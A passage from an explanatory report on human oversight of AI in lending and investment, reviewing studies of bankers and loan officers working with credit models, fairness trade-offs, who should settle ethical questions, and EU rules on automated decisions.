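In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a partnership of this kind with staff and customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks. In 2021 the bank was considering whether to let customers invest in other people's personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending website. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

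Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers already knew. For each loan, the banker rated the risk on a seven-step scale and recommended investing or not. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final rating and recommendation. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying the answer. They picked one of each banker's first recommendations and one of the final ones at random, and paid the banker €10 for each that was correct.

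The bankers moved towards the AI's rating after seeing it, but they kept a good deal of their own judgement. Their final ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one step on average, and their final recommendations differed on 30% of loans.

The bankers' independent thinking made little difference to accuracy. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance with so few bankers. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not make the advice worse. But it didn't improve the advice either, so there was no sign of complementarity.

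The net-gain condition helps to explain why. Each time a banker disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question, a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. If bankers disagreed on 30 loans in every 100 and ended up with three fewer right answers than the AI, they were right in roughly 13 or 14 of those disagreements and wrong in 16 or 17. This nearly even split is perhaps unsurprising, because the bankers had the same seven facts as the AI and could not speak to the borrower.

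### Why customers followed the banker

The researchers then approached customers at two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. For each of ten loans, they offered each customer €100 to invest or keep. Customers decided once without the advice and once with it. At least a tenth of them would receive the real result of one of their decisions.

Yang and colleagues analysed 130 customers in three randomly formed groups:

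| Group | Advice they received | What they heard about its source |
|---|---|---|
| 45 customers | The AI's | An AI |
| 42 customers | The bankers', after seeing the AI's rating | A banker working with an AI |
| 43 customers | The same as the second group | A banker, with no mention of AI |

For each loan, the second and third groups received the recommendation the bankers had given most often. The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans and differed on two.

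Customers followed the advice more often when they knew a banker had taken part. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers had given identical advice, customers in the second group followed it in 79% of their decisions, compared with 68% in the AI group. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

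Yang and colleagues estimate that the second group's payoffs after advice were also about 45% higher than the AI group's, with nearly all of the benefit coming from riskier loans. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives heavy losses a lot of weight, so it doesn't mean that the average customer ended up with 45% more money.

Customers did not seem to think that the banker had made the advice more accurate. They followed advice from a banker with AI about as often as advice from a banker alone, but they should have followed it more if they had valued the combination. In 2024 the researchers ran an online version in which 87 people received the same advice whichever adviser it came from, and were told that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the banker with AI more than the AI alone, this time by about 7 points. Yet when asked beforehand, they had guessed that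 a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time.

The online experiment suggests that people follow a banker more because of emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser. The banker's presence raised this trust mainly among people who were unsure of their own choices. This explanation is less certain than the finding that people follow a banker more, because answers to the questions meant to measure trust in the adviser's competence were not very consistent with one another. Competence may therefore have mattered more than the results suggest.

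This helps a firm whose advice is good. Suppose a banker's presence leads customers to follow the advice in 15 or 16 more decisions out of every 100, whether or not the advice is right. If it is right 70% of the time, about 11 of those decisions move in the right direction and 5 in the wrong one. If the banker is just as persuasive but the advice is right only 40% of the time, about 6 move in the right direction and 9 in the wrong one. A firm could probably get much the same effect by attaching a banker's name to AI advice the banker had barely read, and Yang and colleagues warn about misplaced trust.

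People also follow AI advice when no banker is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them one of two AI-generated recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative. Of these employees, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. People shown the aggressive one took on more risk, but the researchers detected no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice.

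Neither experiment supports using customers' acceptance to measure whether the advice is good. A firm whose clients are more willing to follow "adviser plus AI" still has to check whether the adviser's changes were right.

### What lenders know that the model doesn't

The savings bank's bankers had no extra information about the borrowers, but the lenders that Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied in *Machine + Man* often did. These 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later, and all of them used a platform that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, the platform gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

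Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. But the improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the two groups of lenders did equally well. The lenders' notes included details they knew about their customers, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the beginning.

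The slider made credit risk worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders grew 68% more at the lenders with the slider, and a supplier may accept some late payment to win business, so the added risk wasn't necessarily a mistake. The model predicted repayment, while the people using it were probably also thinking about sales. A test that scores them only on repayment would count some deliberate choices as errors.

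The experiment has limits as evidence for an active partner. Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit too, so Costello and colleagues tested the effect of giving lenders more discretion, not the effect of involving a person at all. Two months is short, and the researchers had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. The published version, Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine plus man* (2020), again reports lower credit risk and higher sales, with stronger effects for customers without social media accounts and in competitive markets.

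*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with similar implications, in which Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang built an AI stock analyst and then gave it human analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The human forecasts helped most for companies whose shares rarely trade, whose assets are mostly intangible, or whose earnings are volatile. Because the AI made the final forecast, the study supports using people's knowledge but doesn't show that they should make the final decision.

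These studies used models from before 2025, and the boundary they found has probably moved since. A supplier's impression of a small company stops being private information once somebody writes it down in a form a model can read. Current language models can read notes, emails and call transcripts that the credit models of 2018 could not, so a lender shouldn't assume that its staff still have more information than its system about the same customers.

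### Where people did worse

If people have no useful extra information, or have reasons to ignore it, the machine may do better alone. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human underwriters with an automated system at a large American car lender. Loans approved by the system earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The system and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' performance fell on complicated, risky ones, which firms often send to a person.

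*Rise of the Machines* (2021), an earlier presentation of the study by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, suggests that incentives were part of the problem. The lender restricted loans worth more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for business and could offer risky borrowers attractive terms just below that threshold. After three years, machine-approved loans just below the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than human-approved ones. A human working as an active partner at this lender might have used the same discretion to offer such terms.

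But the experiment compares people alone with a machine alone, so the machine's better results do not show that the two would do badly together. Someone who makes more errors than the AI can still improve on the AI's decisions if their errors are different and the firm can settle the disagreements well (see the table of disagreements).

Chen and colleagues studied humans and AI working together, using more recent data. A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province relied on human experts until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought people back, partly because it wanted new kinds of customers about whom it had less data. Its AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, and on what terms. A loan officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

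The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended declining 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. They also lent more than it suggested, at lower interest rates and for longer. The draft's introduction describes their average contribution to profit as positive, but its detailed results show that they slightly reduced average profit, to about 13,150 yuan per loan from an estimated 13,380 under the AI's terms. Their changes raised profit on 52% of loans, but a small number of very bad decisions outweighed those gains. A manager who looked only at how often officers improved on the AI would have missed the overall decline.

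Officers did best when they wrote detailed notes about things such as a borrower's suppliers or a relative willing to help with repayments. They did worse when the borrower came from their own home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. In July 2024 the lender began to include loan quality in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, problems such as favouritism and sales pressure did less harm, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. Chen and colleagues show that these conditions were associated with better or worse results, but not that each one caused them.

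### Knowing when to defer

In a field experiment, loan officers who improved on an algorithm's decisions did so by overriding it rarely. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases. The gains came from a few cases where officers noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Officers who could see the main reasons behind each recommendation did not disagree much more often than others, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They approved some good borrowers who would otherwise have been rejected, without approving many more bad ones. Lu does not give the size of these effects in the interview.

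In an earlier experiment at an Asian microloan company, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang varied how much information evaluators received about applicants and whether the machine's decisions came with explanations. When evaluators had both a large amount of information and an explanation, they reduced defaults below the machine's level. With just one of the two, they added nothing to the machine's decisions. The researchers think the combination prompted evaluators to actively reconsider cases and notice details the machine had missed.

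Loan officers may also be better at deciding where to look than at weighing what they find. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* reports that a machine learning model easily beat loan officers at using hard data (facts that fit into a spreadsheet, such as income and cash flow). The officers could handle only a few of these facts at once and concentrated on striking ones, such as a sudden jump in cash flow. But they used these red flags to decide where to ask more questions. At the invented lender, an underwriter might be poor at estimating a 9% default risk but still good at noticing that three missed payments fell in the same few months and phoning the applicant to ask why.

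None of these lending studies tests a professional working with one of today's leading language models. The Chinese lender's system uses methods such as gradient-boosted trees, and Choi and colleagues tested generative AI on customers rather than advisers. Lenders considering a language model as a partner can use the studies to help decide what to measure, but the percentages may not apply to them.

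### When the world changes

A person who is less accurate than a model in normal times may still make different mistakes from the model in abnormal times. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, looked for this effect in American car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Automated systems had learned from years when, for example, a good credit score reliably indicated a steady borrower. When the pandemic began, many people lost their jobs, while payment holidays kept their scores artificially high.

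Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below certain credit score thresholds, past which two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, used automation more often. These borrowers were otherwise similar, so the comparison came close to a random experiment. Before the pandemic, human and automated underwriting did about equally well near the thresholds. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year, 9.1 points within two and 14.3 within three. Human underwriters seem to have reacted to the news by approving smaller loans for shorter periods.

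The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and the estimated increase of 14.3 percentage points is more than five times that rate. Passing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 8 points, so the method scales up small differences in default, along with any error in them. The estimate also applies only to borrowers near the thresholds, most of whom had fairly good credit.

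Still, the finding matters for anyone who tests a partnership during a quiet year. If the lender finds that its AI does slightly better alone, it may let its underwriters go. It would lose a kind of insurance, because underwriters might notice a local factory's closure months before there are enough defaults for the model to learn from. A one-month test can't measure the value of that insurance, but the lender can estimate it roughly from how much a bad year would cost and how much sooner its staff would be likely to react.

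A second AI may be a weaker safeguard than a person. In Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a finance professor at the University of Texas describes research by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, who found that trading agents built on similar language models tend to react to the same signals in the same way. If the reviewer and the system both rely on such models, they are likely to share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is sound.

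### Outcomes that nobody sees

The invented lender's test used its senior underwriters' opinions as the right answers. The real proof of a lending decision is whether the borrower repays, but for many decisions the lender never finds out.

| The AI recommends | The person decides | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Decline | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
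| Approve | Decline | Nothing |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing |

Overrides are hard to score fairly because a lender only learns whether applicants repay if it approves them. Suppose a reviewer approves 50 applicants against the AI's advice and declines another 50 against its advice. If 40 of the first 50 repay, the lender can say that 80% of those overrides were right. It can't calculate a similar figure for the second 50, because the reviewer might have prevented 50 defaults or turned away 50 good customers.

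A lender can't tell from its default rate whether reviewers improve decisions, because a reviewer can push that rate close to zero by declining everyone who isn't obviously safe. The lender also can't safely assume that declined applicants would have repaid as reliably as approved applicants with the same score. A reviewer may have approved one applicant because of a reassuring phone call that nobody recorded, while a declined applicant with the same score may have offered no such reassurance.

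The Chinese study shows how much the answer can depend on assumptions. Chen and colleagues had data only on loans that officers had approved, so they could not see whether officers had turned away good borrowers whom the AI would have accepted. They also had to estimate how each borrower would have repaid under the AI's terms. They assumed that repayments would shrink in proportion to the loan, although someone who owes less at a higher interest rate may behave differently.

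Random assignment avoids much of this guesswork. The hypothetical lender could randomly assign half of its applications to the AI alone and the other half to the AI and a reviewer. The two groups would start out alike, so a lasting difference in profit between them would be due to the reviewers or to chance. The lender still wouldn't learn what any particular declined applicant would have done. It should compare the groups by profit per application, counting declined applications as zero profit, because profit per approved loan would favor whichever group declined more applicants.

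This last point also affects how to interpret the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues. A lender randomly assigned about two million applications to a person or a machine, with equal chances, and about 140,000 of them became loans. The machine's loans were more profitable on average, but people's loans could have earned more in total if people had approved many more of them.

A useful trial may need to be large. If the lender could see every error, it would need about 8,600 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the AI's 4% error rate alone and the 4.88% rate with reviewers. It receives that many in under two months. In practice, the lender sees only defaults and profits, which vary much more for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. It also has to wait a year or more for most defaults to appear, and by then its supplier may have replaced the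 model.

The lender can learn about declined applicants directly by approving a few of them at random. If it made small loans to 100 people who narrowly missed the cut-off, it would lose some money on the extra defaults, but it would find out whether the cut-off is in the right place and whether its reviewers can tell which of the 100 will repay. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using old loans that had already ended, so they knew the outcome of every loan, but their data could not include anyone whom lenders had refused.

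### Testing investment decisions on the past

Investment firms don't have this problem, because they can still look up what happened to the price after a portfolio manager rejects a trade that the AI proposed. Testing a partnership by running it on past data might therefore seem easy.

With language models, such tests can be badly misleading. A model that has read years of articles explaining why a share rose can seem to predict the rise when tested on the same period. "Profit Mirage", a paper Sury describes, found that the best trading agents lost at least half their performance when tested on dates after the model's training data ended. One group of Sury's students built a strategy that appeared to predict the chipmaker Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly, but it failed when they moved the test period to just after the model's training cut-off.

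Sury recommends keeping people in charge of the decision and using language models for reading, flagging and drafting, as several large funds do. That may well be wise, but when a model's results collapse on new data, we learn only that the model was worse than it looked, not that the portfolio manager would have done better.

Past data can't settle that question either, because the manager remembers 2023 as well. Anyone who now reviews a proposal to buy Nvidia shares in January of that year knows that the price went on to rise. A fair test requires the firm to record the AI's proposal and the manager's decision before the market moves, then compare both with later prices. This can take a long time, because even if 55% of a manager's overrides are right, the firm needs nearly 400 of them to distinguish that rate from chance with the usual margin of error. It needs more if many of the overrides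 were effectively the same bet.

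## Deciding who settles ethical questions

Accuracy tests can show the hypothetical lender whether its reviewers spot mistakes, but not what it owes an applicant who has been ill. Someone needs the ethical authority to decide that, and it doesn't have to be the person who reviews the file.

### Separating predictions from values

The hospital applicant's 9% chance of default is a prediction, which the lender can check against what happened to similar borrowers. If people who missed payments while in hospital later default only 6% of the time, the model overestimated the risk. Because 6% is below the 8% cut-off, approving the loan simply corrects that error.

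Suppose, though, that 9% is right, perhaps because the illness used up the applicant's savings. The lender now has to decide whether to show forbearance, meaning that it asks less of someone than its rules allow. Data can show what this would cost. The flat $2,000 per error is too coarse for the purpose, so suppose that on this $15,000 loan the lender earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $9,200 if the borrower defaults. At a risk of 8% it breaks even, since 0.92 × $800 and 0.08 × $9,200 both come to $736. At 9% it expects to lose $100:

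0.91 × $800 − 0.09 × $9,200 = −$100

Whether a lender should give up $100 for somebody who has been in hospital depends on what the lender thinks it owes its customers and on who is entitled to spend the money, so more data on repayment will not settle it.

The two questions overlap somewhat in practice. Somebody chose to build a model that predicts default rather than whether a loan will leave the borrower better off, and somebody decided that missed payments were fair evidence, whatever the reason for them.

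Showing people a prediction of risk can also change how they weigh that risk against other aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) split each decision into two steps: estimating the risk, and balancing it against other goals, such as helping applicants on low incomes. They asked 2,140 members of the public to play officials who either granted government home-improvement loans or decided whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm's risk score made people's predictions more accurate. But in the loan setting it also made them more cautious at every level of risk they perceived, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

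The participants were laypeople recruited online, so the 8.3% figure is weak evidence about professional loan officers. The two-step design is still useful. A lender that prints "9%" in large type on the reviewer's screen may be leading reviewers to give less weight to hardship, even though no manager decided that they should.

### Two conflicts that better predictions don't settle

Fairness between groups raises a similar problem. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 900 applicants would repay. In group B, 800 would, perhaps because applicants in group B have less family money to fall back on.

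Under one standard of fairness, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so should people who would default. Under another, approved borrowers should default at the same rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B, with equal chances | Group B, with equal default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 810 of 900 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
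| Future defaulters approved | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 2.4% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

If the lender gives both groups equal chances, group B's approved loans default more than twice as often. If it tightens the cut-off for group B until the default rates match, it turns away 25% of that group's good borrowers, compared with 10% of group A's. It can't meet both standards while the groups repay at different rates and the model lets some defaulters through. A more accurate model would narrow the gap, but somebody would still have to choose. (Fair-lending law may rule out some of the choices, including separate cut-offs.)

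Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, met a related difficulty with real data. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they struggled to get satisfactory fairness scores for a lending model when they tried to protect applicants from both gender and nationality bias. They eventually removed gender and nationality from the model's inputs, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. Whether equal treatment is worth that loss of accuracy is a value judgment.

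A sale can also be profitable and accurately predicted, yet wrong for the customer. Suppose a second applicant wants to borrow $15,000 at 12% interest and can comfortably afford to repay it over four years at $395 a month. The lender's system recommends offering seven years at $265 a month instead, and correctly predicts that the customer will accept and repay. The customer pays about $3,300 more in interest, but a backup checker who looks for errors will find none in the file.

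The same seven-year loan might be a kindness to the applicant who has just left hospital on a reduced income. The model's profit estimate doesn't distinguish between the two customers.

### Why people want a person to decide

Some researchers hold that people should make the final decisions however capable AI becomes. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI may work as a collaborator but insists that people retain "ultimate authority". Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, would leave the basic goals and the critical decisions to human operators. Both works state this principle more than they test it. The principle also doesn't specify which people should decide, since either a board that sets lending policy or a reviewer who approves one loan would satisfy it.

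Accountability is a more specific reason. If the lender declines the applicant who was in hospital, somebody should be able to say why and face consequences if the reason was bad. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but the lender can't discipline it. Supporters of automated limits reply that the manager who approved the 8% cut-off can explain it and can be fired over it. That seems right for ordinary declines, but it works less well when the policy doesn't cover the case. If no manager considered what to do about illness, none can give a reason, and the reviewer may be the first person in the firm to think about it.

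Rules are also bound to miss some circumstances. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. But a lender can rewrite its rules. It can add a question about illness to the application form, and a current language model can read a letter from a hospital. By the tenth such letter, the case is no longer unusual, and the lender has little excuse for leaving the decision to whoever handles the file. The argument for human judgement is therefore strongest for the first applicant of a kind and weakens with each later one.

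Applicants may also want somebody to hear them out. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. One American participant gave an example close to the hospital case: a child falls out of a tree, and the medical bills make it harder for the family to pay for everything else. The researchers say such people want "negotiability". Applicants who negotiate ask for an exception without disputing the data or the rule that led to the decline.

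The workshops took place in late 2019, and the participants mostly discussed hypothetical systems. They thought of AI as rigid and incapable of compassion. Some of those opinions may have changed now that language models can discuss a customer's troubles at length and with apparent sympathy. But a sympathetic conversation, whether with an AI or a human in a call centre, is of limited use if nobody behind it has the power to make an exception.

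A drawback of negotiation is that it favours people who ask. Suppose illness puts 50 of the lender's applicants just above the cut-off each month, and 20 of them phone to explain. If a reviewer approves all 20, the other 30 are still declined, though they are no less deserving and some may have been too ill to call.

### The risks of leaving it to staff

Two reviewers may treat the same illness differently. An American participant in the workshops described calling a credit card company at 11:00 and again at 1:00 and getting two different answers. Some participants liked this inconsistency because it gave them another chance, but it is harder to defend to someone who called only once and got the less favorable reviewer.

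One remedy is to tie exceptions to facts that someone else can check. In the field experiment that Tian Lu described to Arizona State University, loan decisions improved only when officers intervened in a disciplined way and relied on identifiable signals instead of intuition. Lu was discussing repayment predictions, but a lender could handle hardship decisions the same way. A reviewer might record that the applicant supplied a hospital letter and had paid on time before and since. Reviewers would still differ, but a manager could at least see where. Han's experiment with the refreshed credit model showed that software isn't perfectly consistent either.

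Discretion can also let prejudice back in. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the people who approved loans on a microlending platform. They found both preference-based bias, where evaluators like one group more, and belief-based bias, where evaluators think one group is more creditworthy. Both favoured women. A lender can use repayment data to correct a mistaken belief, but a preference doesn't depend on the data.

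A 2019 experiment had already pointed to this risk. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked laypeople to predict loan defaults and defendants' behaviour before trial with the help of a risk score. Nearly every way of presenting the score improved their accuracy. But participants couldn't judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they responded to the score in racially biased ways.

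Defenders of human judgement can fairly answer that models learn prejudice too, from records of past decisions. If both the person and the model may be biased, the question is whether each limits the other's bias.

Critics also worry that a reviewer can make a bad system look respectable. Suppose the lender's model unfairly penalises 300 people a month for gaps in payment during an illness, and reviewers correct 15 of those cases. The lender can truthfully say that a person considers every application, and can point to 15 grateful customers. The other 285 are no better off, and the lender is under less pressure to fix the model. Some reviewers who keep seeing the same injustice will report it, but each of the eight would correct only about two such cases a month and might not notice a pattern.

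Finally, the decision may not be the reviewer's to make. Giving up $100 on each of 50 loans a month costs the owners $60,000 a year, so that choice arguably belongs to the board. Legislators decide which grounds for refusing a loan are unlawful. Green and Chen point out that in government, a systematic change in how officials weigh risk amounts to a change in public policy that nobody debated. Some choices belong to the customer. If the second applicant sees both loans side by side, with the extra $3,300 clearly stated, and still prefers to pay $265 a month, a reviewer who refuses is overriding an adult's decision about their own budget.

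Boards and legislators can't read every file, so a reviewer still has to decide whether a particular hospital stay counts under a rule about illness. But applying the rule is a much smaller job than writing it, and leaves less room for the reviewer's own sympathies.

### An experiment with fair and discriminatory AI

Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether professionals overseeing an AI would prevent discrimination. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring half of the study, applicants did sums for five minutes. For the lending half, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back. They returned 108 points on average. "Repayment" therefore measured willingness to share, since illness or job loss could not prevent anyone from repaying.

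The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The generic version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

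The professionals barely followed either version. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the study, shows that they also rated the two versions as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them.

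The bankers would have earned more by following the AI:

| Average points repaid | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| By the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers' own choices did no better than picking at random. The AI's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test. In the table, the fair version scored about five points less per loan than the generic one.

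The effects on discrimination were small and mixed. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when she and a male applicant were otherwise alike. The bankers among them showed no detectable preference by gender or nationality. With the fair AI, the professionals' overall preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, professionals became less likely to choose Italians, and male professionals who had favoured women began to favour men. The conference paper describes a bias against women among users of the generic AI overall, but the detailed results in the full report show only a weaker preference for women, so the reversal is best treated as a finding about the male professionals.

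Before they saw any applicants, only 17% of the overseers said gender was irrelevant to their choice, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These stated preferences influenced their choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI neither helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, which some researchers had feared, nor restrained them. German professionals were as biased against Italians with the fair AI as without it.

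The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they generally sided with the employer. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which the experiment had not given them. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers support the worry about legitimacy, because reviewers who believe their job is to represent the bank are unlikely to protect an applicant from the bank's policy.

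EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well. The second is less certain, because people who follow a heavily biased AI only slightly more often than chance must also dilute much of its bias, along with its accuracy. The professionals were also choosing between strangers for a few euros, with no documents to read and nobody to phone. Their choices show how people use discretion when they have little information, much like a reviewer with eight minutes per file, but show less about how a loan officer with an hour and a hospital letter would decide.

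### Three places for the decision

The lender could give ethical authority to the reviewer of each case, to a committee that takes the hard ones, or to whoever sets the policy and the model's objective (the result that the model is built to achieve). For the applicant with a 9% risk, the choice makes a practical difference:

| | Reviewer | Committee | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to this applicant | Probably approved if the reviewer is sympathetic and learns of the illness | Approved or declined a week or two later, with written reasons | Approved at once if the policy allows for illness, and declined if it doesn't |
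| What happens to the other 49 | Depends on who reviews them and whether they call | The same answer, if the lender treats the decision as a precedent | The same answer for everyone who can document an illness |
| Main weakness | Inconsistency and personal bias | Delay and cost | Circumstances that nobody foresaw |

The reviewer is the quickest of the three and the only one who may speak to the applicant. But reviewers can use their authority only if the firm lets their decisions stand, and the Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that many would not think to use it.

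A committee can hear arguments from people with different jobs, and its members can challenge one another's prejudices. But using it for all 50 cases would be wasteful. If five people spend 20 minutes on each case, they use about 83 hours of staff time a month. At $60 an hour, that costs $5,000, the same amount the lender would expect to lose by approving all 50. The committee is worth the expense for the first hospital case, when nobody knows what the answer should be, and for the occasional file that no earlier decision covers.

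The board might adopt a policy of accepting a risk of up to 10% when an applicant can show that illness caused the missed payments. If the 50 applicants have an average risk of 9%, this costs about $5,000 a month, a figure the board can see before it votes. The lender would also add a question about illness to the form, so that the 30 people who never phoned get the same treatment as the 20 who did. Alternatively, the lender could have the model ignore payments missed during a documented illness. That would be simpler to run, but the model would underestimate these applicants' risk, and the lender would no longer see what its forbearance costs.

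The experiment gives some support to acting at the policy level. The professionals didn't prefer the fair AI or notice that it was fairer, yet taking gender out of the model still changed whom they chose. Policy is also the only way for the lender to settle the conflict between the two fairness measures. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can't see that the lender turns away 25% of good borrowers in one group and 10% in another, and couldn't correct this by changing single decisions. With the seven-year loan, a reviewer may well be the first to notice that a customer could afford the shorter one, but the lender will go on recommending the longer loan to everybody else until someone changes what the system is set to maximise.

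So the board should probably settle any ethical question that comes up often. Reviewers would apply its answer, and the committee would decide cases the answer doesn't cover. Suppose the next applicant missed three payments while caring for a sick child. The new rule covers only the applicant's own illness, so the system recommends a decline. The reviewer notices the gap and sends the file to the committee, which approves the loan and writes down why. If several similar files arrive that year, the board has a reason to widen the rule.

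## Meeting the legal minimum for human involvement

The hypothetical lender chose to write its hardship rule and set up its committee, but it must also follow the law. Some places give applicants a right to have a person involved, while others don't require one. Suppose the lender could be based in any of these places, with the same 10,000 applications a month and eight reviewers.

### The European Union's rule on fully automated decisions

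Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right belongs to individuals, so it normally doesn't cover loans to companies or a bank's own share trading.

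There are three exceptions. A firm may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The lender can therefore comply either by involving a person in every decision, so that none is solely automated, or by letting the AI decide under one of the exceptions and making a person available to anyone who asks.

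The first way requires more than a signature. In their joint 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities warned that firms can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Reading 10,000 files a month properly, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,330 hours. Eight reviewers have 1,280 hours a month between them, so the lender would need about 21 reviewers.

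The second way takes much less staff time. If 200 applicants a month asked for a person to review their case, reading their files would take about 67 hours, which would leave plenty of time to phone them. But the authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. They accept that a very large number of cases can make routine human review impractical, provided the firm can show that no less intrusive method would work.

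Health information makes the second way harder. The lender's board considered automatically approving applicants who could document an illness. A hospital letter is health data, a special category that the GDPR protects more strictly. A firm can base a fully automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The lender would have to ask for that consent on the application form or send these files to a person.

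In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right with exceptions to a list of circumstances in which firms may use fully automated decisions. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which would remove much of the doubt about the second way. The proposal is separate from the Commission's amendment to the AI Act, and the original wording applies until legislators adopt a new one.

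### When a credit score counts as the decision

A human decision at the lender may not be enough if an automated score from another company has effectively determined the outcome. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this issue in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers loans in almost all cases.

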